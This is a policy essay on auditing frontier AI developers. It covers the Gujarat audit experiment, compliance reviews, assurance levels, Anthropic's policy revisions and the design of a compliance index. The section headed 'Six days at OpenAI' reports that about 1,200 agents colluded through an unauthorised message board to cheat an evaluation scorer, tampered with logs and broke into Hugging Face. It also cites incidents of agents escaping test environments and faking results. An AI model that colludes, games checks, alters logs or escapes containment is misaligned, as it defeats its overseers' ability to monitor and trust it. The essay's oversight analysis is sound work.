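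Knowing a developer's capacity can still help to test some of its claims. If a developer says it cannot train a model large enough for a law to cover, a large site under its control would be good evidence against that claim. A regulator can also use evidence that the site exists to decide when to start asking questions. But images of the building cannot show whether staff carried out the safety tests they had promised before a training run.

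## Audits and compliance reviews inside AI companies

An outsider usually has to go into the company to check whether staff ran a promised test. But the company decides whom to let in and often pays for the review, so a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this incentive matters comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

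Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution in the air and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

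Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system, which had four parts:

- *Random assignment.* The researchers picked each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant could not replace it.
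- *Central payment.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- *Accuracy pay.* In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

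Rechecking one in five audit visits can deter auditors from routinely falsifying results. If checkers independently have a 20% chance of repeating each visit, and an auditor falsifies the results of ten visits, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that they will repeat at least one of those ten.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the usual system, where the auditors weren't expecting these visits. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants, calculated from the study's estimates.

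| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the usual system, the auditors' figures clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look implausible. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

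The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the drop was not simply the result of attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system, and nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain the pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those to readings just above it. Honest reports changed conduct where a bad report was expensive. (The average also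 depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting their influence reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14.)

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the system contributed, because they introduced the parts as a package. The parts probably also depend on one another. A randomly chosen auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and higher pay alone would just mean more money for the same false report. There is some separate evidence on paying auditors for accuracy, since this began only in the second year, when reported pollution under the new system jumped. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed that year could explain the jump.

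Parts of the Gujarat system would be hard to copy in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can examine a frontier developer. Choosing at random between two of them achieves little if one already works for the company. Back-checks also require a second team to be able to repeat the measurement. That team can rerun a test of a model, but it can't as easily recheck a judgement that executives gave the result enough weight.

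### What a reviewer can see from inside

A reviewer inside OpenAI could probably have settled much of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by reading the company's usage logs and unpublished test results. Early drafts of the safety framework might also show whether OpenAI intended its narrower reading of the rule when it wrote the rule.

Inside access matters most for four kinds of evidence, one of which is evidence about models that customers never see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a developer has many models, including research versions and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the main product is well controlled and miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company. They call this an *abstraction error*, meaning treating a conclusion about a part as if it held for the whole.

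A reviewer can also check the security of model weights by asking for the list of people with access, comparing it with the access logs, and seeing whether the list still includes former employees. A company may protect its public product well but leave its stored weights exposed.

Decision records, such as meeting notes and release checklists, show who saw a test result and when. If the approval is dated before the test finished, the reviewer has found a violation that no outside test of the model would reveal. A reviewer with a full list of the company's tests, including unpublished ones, can check whether the results in the system card are typical and rerun a sample of the tests.

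### Choices in a compliance review

A *compliance review* is an outside party's check of whether a company follows its own safety framework. By May 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, but only Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could arrange one. The paper distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risks.

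Choosing a reviewer is difficult because few organisations have all the necessary skills. The four largest accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets but have little experience of frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths. Law firms are good at interviews, and security firms know how to examine computer systems. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a big accounting firm could hire specialists with the skills it lacks.

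They favour the accounting firms partly because the firms have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues are less confident in reputation. They note that false reports should be rarer where a few large firms dominate auditing, but that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without oversight by a regulator.

The evidence a reviewer sees matters at least as much. Homewood and colleagues sort this evidence into four kinds, and the table gives an example of each for a hypothetical promise to test every model before staff use it.

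| Kind of evidence | Example | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | An organisation chart that names the head of testing | Somebody is responsible |
| Procedural | The written testing procedure and the test report | A process exists, and staff recorded using it |
| Operational | Interviews with the engineers, or watching them run a test | How staff do the work in practice |
| Technical | System logs with the times of the tests and of first use | Whether the tests came first |

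A review that examines only structural evidence is similar to coding a country's constitution, because it records formal commitments rather than practice. Logs come closest to showing what a company does in practice, but they are also the most sensitive material and the most expensive to examine.

The reviewer then needs pass-or-fail criteria for each promise. The easiest option is to use the framework's own wording, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation when the wording is vague. A stricter option is to break each promise into *controls*, specific measures that either exist or don't. Homewood and colleagues use the example of keeping a *safety case* (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe) accurate after release. The controls might include two named people who monitor it, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer checks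 a random selection of controls. Reviewers can also grade how well developed each process is on a scale of one to five, though Homewood and colleagues consider this more than a compliance review needs.

Controls make the result of a review clearer, but they don't determine who interprets the company's promise. In this scheme, the company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls before the review. A company that prefers a lenient reading of its framework can write that reading into the controls and pass honestly.

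A company can publish nothing, a detailed report with its plans for fixing problems, or something in between. Secrecy has some benefits, since staff may speak more openly if their mistakes won't appear in the press. Nuclear power stations review one another through an international association that keeps the results confidential, although a station may announce that a review took place. Homewood and colleagues combine the choices into three packages.

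| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big accounting firm | Accounting firm and evaluation organisation | Accounting firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Test of compliance | The framework's own wording | A few controls | A detailed set of controls |
| Made public | That the review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
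| Response to violations | No delay to any work | Some delays until a few key areas comply | Some delays until more key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

Outsiders would learn little more from the minimalist package than from a clean self-report, and the company could choose to be reviewed when it expected to do well. The comprehensive package would be far more informative, but the company would still hire the reviewer.

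Giving outside auditors access to a company carries risks. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that came through outside parties. Staff may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or own shares that would lose value. But employees sometimes tell an auditor things they haven't told their managers.

### Four levels of assurance

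Two reports of no violations can be based on very different amounts of work. To show this difference, Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how confident an auditor can be. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Could detect | Could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
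| 2. Moderate | Months; decision records, samples of logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of tests; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years; every model, process and decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly several million dollars a year |
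| 4. Very high | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year and did not consider levels 3 and 4 feasible yet.

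At level 1, tests of the model may be independent, but the auditor judges the company's conduct mainly from what the company reports. Level 2 is the lowest level at which the auditor relies mostly on evidence it gathered directly, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model it examined is the one customers use.

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds something without good reason, as financial auditors can. This is fairer than having outsiders penalise a company for its silence, because an auditor who has seen a test report mentioned in an email knows that the report exists, while someone reading a blank survey answer has to guess whether there is one.

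Their treatment of payment is less convincing. They want auditors to disclose financial ties at every level and call for urgent study of alternatives to payment by the company, but they require another source of payment only at level 3. The false reports in Gujarat came from short, routine audits, which are closer to level 1. If the same incentives operate in AI, someone other than the company needs to pay for level 1 audits too. Several contributors also work for organisations that could carry out or sell such audits, including Apollo Research and the safety-testing company UL Solutions, so these contributors have some interest in demand for audits.

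### The industry's view

The companies that would have to let the auditors in are more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, says in its report on outside assessment that assessors can confirm a developer's own tests, test the model by different methods, and supply expertise the company lacks. The report does not cover auditing or regulatory compliance. It treats outside assessment as an addition to internal safety work and lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors.

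The Forum says that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that companies should protect training data and model weights. It has good reasons for some of this, since a detailed account of how a safeguard works could help somebody get around it, and nobody can recall stolen weights. Repeating a full set of tests also takes a lot of time and computing power, and an exact repetition may be impossible because models don't always give the same answer twice. The Forum adds that few organisations can yet do this work well and securely.

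It matters a great deal who decides what information an assessor needs. An assessor can confirm the result of one test with little information, but needs a list of all the tests to find out whether the company left an embarrassing one out of its system card. The company may think that list goes beyond the minimum. The Forum itself acknowledges that documents describe how safeguards are meant to work, not how they perform in operation, so assessors have reason to see more than documents.

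Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. An auditor at an AI company could read documents on the premises, use a monitored laptop, or divide the work so that nobody sees everything. This is a strong answer for decision records and test results, but a weaker one for model weights, because a single leak could do permanent damage. However, a reviewer can check who has access to the weights without holding a copy.

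### Six days at OpenAI

In August 2026, three outsiders published what they had learned inside OpenAI about how its agents came to break into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent a total of six days on site at the company. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies the risks of AI systems acting against their developers.

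They could describe things that the victim could not have seen. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym, the set of hacking challenges they were taking. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly working in isolation, used an unauthorised message board. They spent days trying to trick the automated scorer into accepting their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators concluded that the attack grew out of this work and that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked.

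Explaining the attack required access to the agents' messages and reasoning, and the explanation affects the remedy. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports the researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The investigators still had to trust OpenAI for some things. They depended on records the company had kept, and agents had tried to alter logs. OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, although Wijk and colleagues looked at activity from 26 June onwards. OpenAI could also remove material from the published report. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but the assurance is more credible coming from the investigators than from OpenAI.

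The three investigators also had little time. Even if each worked eight hours a day for all six days, they had 144 hours on site, or about seven minutes for each of the 1,200 agents. They apparently gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and SC Media UK reports that they found these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, so the investigators may have relied partly on OpenAI's models to study the conduct of OpenAI's models.

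The investigators took no fee, in line with METR's policy, so they did not have the Gujarat auditors' most obvious incentive. But they needed OpenAI's consent to do the work, and an organisation that hopes to be let in again may still feel some pressure. The investigation examined what the agents did and why. It was not a compliance review, because it did not examine whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework.

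The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with the ability to run the models involved and study their training data. Messages can show what an agent was trying to do, but finding out how it learned to behave that way may take experiments on the model.

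### Who chooses the assessor now

The arrangements differ most in how much control they leave with the organisation under examination.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual audit in Gujarat | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, by lot | A central fund | The plant and the regulator |
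| Voluntary compliance review | The company | The company | Whoever the company decides |
| METR's investigation | OpenAI had to agree to admit the investigators | No fee, but OpenAI supplied computing credits | The public, apart from redactions |
| Evaluation under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Presumably the Commission | The Commission; the public may not |

The European Commission has the strongest powers of these assessors. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. Because the Commission appoints these experts, they gain no future business from the developer by being lenient. But the Act also protects trade secrets, so the Commission could learn that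 a company broke the rules without the public seeing the evidence.

The US states of Illinois and California have also started to address audits, Illinois through SB 315 and California through a registry of auditors. Gujarat's experience is a warning against relying on audit requirements or lists of approved auditors. Gujarat had both, but plants still bought false reports because they continued to choose and pay their auditors. Having a public body choose the auditors would help only if that body were independent of the companies. The World Bank, for example, was not independent of the governments it ranked in *Doing Business*.

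In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a signatory can presumably choose and pay its own auditor and withhold an unfavorable report.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators continuously, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators present all year can watch decisions as people make them, and staff can't tidy up before a visit. But people who share an office for months may start to think alike. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, although in their own experiment better incentives made auditors much more honest. Equivalent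 incentives for embedded evaluators would be outside funding, a fixed term that the company can't cut short and a right to publish what they find.

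## How a de facto index of AI safety compliance could be built

An evaluator with full access to a company and freedom to publish anything still needs a standard to judge it by. Anyone scoring AI developers on what they do, as CIRIGHTS scores governments, has to choose between judging each company by its own promises and judging all of them by a common list of obligations.

### Scoring companies against their own promises

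A company has little basis to object when outsiders hold it to its own rules, and the scorers don't have to decide what good safety practice is. Those rules also have some legal force in California, and soon will in New York.

The weakness is that each company writes the standards it is measured against. Josephine Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, argues that New York's law gives developers a reason to write undemanding frameworks, because these are easier to follow. A company that promised almost nothing could get a perfect score, as could a country whose constitution promises few rights.

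It isn't always clear which promises to use, either. Anthropic has a voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate document it wrote to meet its legal duties. Nathan Calvin of Encode calls the legal document weaker and says it contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If he is right, Anthropic could get different scores for the same conduct, depending on which document the scorers chose.

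A company can also rewrite its promises. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause.

### Anthropic's revised pause commitment

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if they were about to reach a new level of dangerous ability and it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. The table combines Williams and Freund's account of what changed, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, with the conditions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

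| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it lacked the required safeguards | Anthropic promises to delay mainly if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with similar models have strong safeguards and it hasn't matched them |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
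| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic would make a formal case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A single, higher threshold, with no promise to make that case |

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), adds that it may be impossible for any developer to meet the highest security requirements alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

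The old promise was also less firm than many people thought. A footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always change the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments. Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, a critic of the revision, similarly prefers breaking commitments openly to breaking them silently later (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

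Whatever its merits, the revision would make a score based on Anthropic's own promises hard to compare over time. Suppose a company has 20 obligations in 2025 and meets 14 of them, or 70%. In 2026 it deletes four that it had been failing to meet and changes nothing else. Its score rises to 14 out of 16, or 87.5%. If scorers also judge its 2026 conduct against the 2025 text, they still get 70%, and readers can see that the increase came entirely from deleting obligations.

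A company can have good reasons to delete a rule, so scorers should publish the reason along with both results. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to its most capable models, so the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was outsiders getting past the safeguards on its products. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet, and Anthropic began applying it that same month.

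Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its policy, before the revision, gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. An index that deducted points for such declarations would also discourage companies from making them. It should not penalize the declaration, and should count only a failure to act on it as a violation.

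### A common list of obligations

If every company is scored against a common list, none can improve its score by weakening its own framework. Human rights researchers have had such a list for decades because governments negotiated the treaties that define the rights. No equivalent covers all AI developers. The EU's code of practice comes closest, but it is voluntary and written for one market. Anthropic's policy includes recommendations for the whole industry, but competitors are unlikely to accept a standard that a rival wrote.

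*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) shows how much judgement a common standard can require. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators, covering whether a framework would work if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. Graders mark the framework from A to F on each criterion. For instance, one indicator is whether the staff who carry out the framework have enough autonomy, which two careful graders could easily disagree about. The rubric's designers admit that many criteria are hard to measure objectively and are probably not equally important.

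They suggest a *Delphi study* as one way to handle this, in which experts grade separately, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may then change their grades. This can correct misunderstandings, although experts may defer to the most prominent participant.

A common standard could also be wrong. Williams and Freund warn against settling on one approach too early, since the risks and the methods of controlling them are still changing. Schwab notes that there is not yet an authoritative standard for judging whether a framework is good enough, and wants New York's regulator to write minimum criteria.

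Legislation might eventually settle some of the index's content. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes federal-style principles for AI laws, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside each company. But he runs one of the companies that such a law would cover, and lawmakers may take years to agree on the details.

Until then, the most workable design is probably to give each company two scores, one for a short list of obligations that most frameworks or laws already contain and one for the company's own promises. Averaging the scores would hide the difference between them, which is the most useful information. A company that scores 90% on its own promises and 50% on the common list probably has a weak framework, while one with the opposite results may have promised more than it could deliver.

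### Turning obligations into indicators

An index needs rules for what evidence coders should accept. Coders can give each obligation one of three codes: *compliance observed*, *violation observed* or *not observable*. The table applies these codes to three obligations that could belong on a common list.

| Obligation | Compliance observed | Violation observed | Not observable |
|---|---|---|---|
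| Publish the results of tests for dangerous abilities by the day of release | A saved copy shows that the results were public that day | The results appeared later or not at all | Nobody can establish when the results appeared |
| Give access to model weights only to staff who need it | An outside reviewer compares the access list with the logs and finds nobody who shouldn't be there | A reviewer finds unjustified access, or the company admits it | Only the company has described its controls |
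| Apply the required safeguards when a model reaches a risk threshold | A reviewer confirms that the safeguards were in place in time | The safeguards were missing after the deadline | Nobody outside has checked, or the date of the threshold is in dispute |

Publishing test results is the easiest item to code. The late system card for GPT-4o would violate the common list, whether or not OpenAI had promised to publish sooner. The same-day card for GPT-5.3-Codex would count as compliance. Coders need to define a release in advance, for example as the first day that anyone outside the company and its testers can use the model, so that calling a version a preview doesn't change how it is coded.

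The security of model weights is much harder to check. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic said it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues. The figure could mean that its security had been poor, that it had searched unusually hard, or both. Amodei said that AI tools were finding problems on this scale across the industry. Without an outside check, coders should mark the obligation to secure weights as not observable and note that the company reports improvements. The absence of known thefts wouldn't establish compliance, because a skilled thief may leave no trace.

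For the third obligation, coders must establish both when a model reached the threshold and what the company did next. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to reach it is for the company to observe or expect AI abilities to improve at double the earlier rate, where AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains much of the increase.

People with access to similar evidence disagreed about when this happened. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but those models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic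 acceleration" threshold. METR estimated that abilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this decision on the company's expectations for future models and its overall progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In a system card dated 9 November, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the filing covers the company's research as a whole.

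Coders can avoid deciding who was right by taking 15 July as the earliest credible date and 10 November as the latest. If the required safeguards were in place by 15 July, the company complied on either view. If they were still missing a reasonable period after 10 November, it did not comply. If the company added them in between, coders record "not observable" until better evidence settles the date.

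Outsiders can verify only some of the required actions. At this threshold Anthropic promises to publish regular risk reports that at least one outside party has reviewed, and anyone can check whether the reviews appear. It also promises to keep logs of all its critical AI development work, which only insiders can confirm. Anthropic has since postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Its policy requires a delay only in limited circumstances, so the postponement is evidence of caution but not necessarily of compliance with a particular rule.

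### Recording who supplied the evidence

Each code should show whether the evidence came from an outsider, a reviewer to whom the company gave access, or the company itself. A company's claim that it complied should never be enough to code "compliance observed", but its admission of a violation should usually be enough to code "violation observed", because companies seldom have a reason to invent violations.

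A goal that Anthropic set itself in February 2026 shows why the label matters. The company promised to develop an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that would match or beat the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the comparison, ran it and reported that it had succeeded. The result may well be accurate, but if an index coded it in the same way as an outsider's test, readers could not tell the two apart.

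Reviewers' findings need a further label when readers can't see the evidence behind them. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR had the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Because METR saw the evidence and reached its own view, an index can use findings like these as long as the index marks them as findings that nobody else can reproduce.

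### Scores with a range

Once coders have finished, they can calculate the lowest and highest scores that fit the evidence. Suppose a company has 20 obligations. Coders observe that it met nine and violated three, but they can't tell whether it met the other eight.

- If it violated all eight, it met 9 out of 20, or 45%.
- If it met all eight, it met 17 out of 20, or 85%.

The company's rate of compliance is therefore between 45% and 85%, if the 12 observed codes are correct. This range isn't a confidence interval, and the evidence gives no reason to think the true rate is more likely to be near the middle.

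Ignoring the unknown cases and reporting 9 out of 12, or 75%, would probably overstate compliance. Companies have more reason to keep promises that outsiders can check, so they are likely to have kept a smaller share of the eight hidden obligations than of the 12 visible ones. Similarly, autocracies seem to exaggerate growth less in the figures that trading partners also record.

Counting every unknown as a failure gives 45%. That figure measures how much compliance outsiders have been able to confirm, which is close to what Wang and colleagues measured for the White House commitments. It isn't an estimate of how often the company complies, and anyone who reported it as one would be accusing the company of eight violations without evidence.

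An audit narrows the range. Suppose a reviewer examines five of the eight hidden obligations and finds that the company met four and violated one.

| | Met | Violated | Not observable | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence only | 9 | 3 | 8 | 45% to 85% |
| After an audit of five obligations | 13 | 4 | 3 | 65% to 80% |
| After an audit of all eight, if it met two of the last three | 15 | 5 | 0 | 75% |

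Each obligation that the audit settles narrows the range by five percentage points, whether the finding is good or bad. The type of audit also matters. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy. Such a review could establish that managers sent a risk report to the board on time, but not that the safeguards in the report work.

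Ranges make companies harder to rank, but the result is more honest. A company with a range of 45% to 85% may be better or worse than one with a range of 60% to 70%. Scorers could safely place both above a company with a range of 20% to 40%.

The calculation counts every obligation equally, although protecting model weights matters more than publishing a document on time. Suppose protecting model weights is one of the eight hidden obligations, and scorers count it five times. The total becomes 24 points, and the range widens to 37.5% (9 ÷ 24) to 87.5% (21 ÷ 24). If the most important obligations are also the hardest to observe, weighting obligations by importance will make the score less certain.

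### Where the human rights model strains

The 2023 edition of the human rights grades based on CIRIGHTS compared 195 countries (Mark, Frost and Sylvester 2023, in *Global Rights Project 2023 Annual Report*). An index of frontier AI developers would cover about ten companies, far too few for the latent variable models that researchers use to detect changes in monitors' standards, and one disputed code could move a company several places in the ranking. But scorers could study ten companies much more closely than CIRIGHTS can study 195 governments, and could publish the evidence for every code.

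AI safety violations also leave fewer witnesses. A prisoner beaten by officers knows it happened and may survive to report it. If a company skips a test and nothing goes wrong, no one outside the company is hurt or has a reason to complain. The capture-recapture method needs separate lists of cases, and there may be none for AI safety. Employees are the best substitute for victims as witnesses. Anthropic's policy requires it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so many people could challenge a misleading public version, though none of them would be independent of the company.

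Secrecy is also harder to interpret in AI safety. Unlike a government hiding how its guards treat prisoners, an AI developer has a good reason to hide how it protects its model weights, so coders can't treat a refusal to publish security details as suspicious in itself. They can check whether the company says where it has removed something and why, and whether an outside reviewer thought the reason was fair. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in its risk reports and asks its outside reviewers to comment on them.

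The standards change quickly too. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and changed its definition of the research threshold in at least two of the four that followed the February rewrite. It admits the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. Evidence can also be out of date by the time it is ready. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to learn whether its models could help people do dangerous biological work, but says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

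The most serious difficulty is that the failures people fear most are rare. Suppose an inspector examines 20 randomly chosen occasions on which a company should have followed a rule and finds no violation. If the company breaks the rule on a share *v* of all occasions, the probability that all 20 inspections come out clean is

(1 − *v*)²⁰.

To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

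*v* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

A company that breaks the rule about one time in seven would still pass all 20 inspections about 5% of the time, assuming the inspector never misses a violation. If the inspector catches only 60% of violations, a company that breaks the rule about 23% of the time would have the same chance of passing.

It would take 299 clean inspections to rule out a violation rate above 1%. That is feasible for some obligations. For example, a reviewer could check 299 decisions to grant access to model weights, perhaps in a few days. But no company has 299 frontier model releases to inspect, let alone 299 occasions when a model reached a dangerous threshold. An index can therefore provide good evidence about routine conduct but very little about how a company would behave in an emergency. Even perfect routine compliance wouldn't show that the chance of a catastrophe was low,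 because a single failure could cause one.

### Scoring states as well

Governments have also made promises about AI. In 2024 the Council of Europe, which works to uphold human rights across the continent, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States that join must assess possible harms from AI, provide remedies to people whose rights are violated, and protect principles such as privacy, equality and transparency when public bodies use AI.

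Independent scoring would be useful because the convention relies on states' own reports. Lawyers at Bird & Bird called this mechanism vague, with no strict criteria for enforcement, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. Turkmenistan's reports on torture show how little such a system can reveal.

In one respect, states would be easier to score than AI developers. If a government computer program wrongly stops someone's benefits, that person knows about it and can complain, and journalists and courts may take up the case. Coders could collect these accounts and judge whether people get an explanation and a remedy, much as they now judge whether defendants get a fair trial.

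The convention's text gives coders less detail, however. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces how negotiators lowered the level of protection. Early drafts gave people specific rights, including the right to know when they were dealing with an AI system and to have a human review a decision. The July 2023 draft removed these rights. Stoyanova argues that broad principles don't necessarily create weak obligations, because states must interpret them consistently with human rights law. Coders would still have to decide what each principle requires in practice, and governments could dispute their reading.

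A state's compliance with the convention would also be weak evidence of how frontier developers behave. The early drafts regulated private companies directly, but the final version binds only states and leaves them considerable freedom over how to deal with companies that aren't acting for a public body. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. A government could score well while developers in its territory ignored their own safety frameworks, so an index should never combine government and developer scores.

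Signing the convention does not create the full set of obligations. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the EU, eleven Council of Europe members and five other countries had signed, but none had ratified. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Until it binds a state, scorers should record that the state has nothing yet to comply with, rather than recording compliance or a violation.

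### Gaming the index

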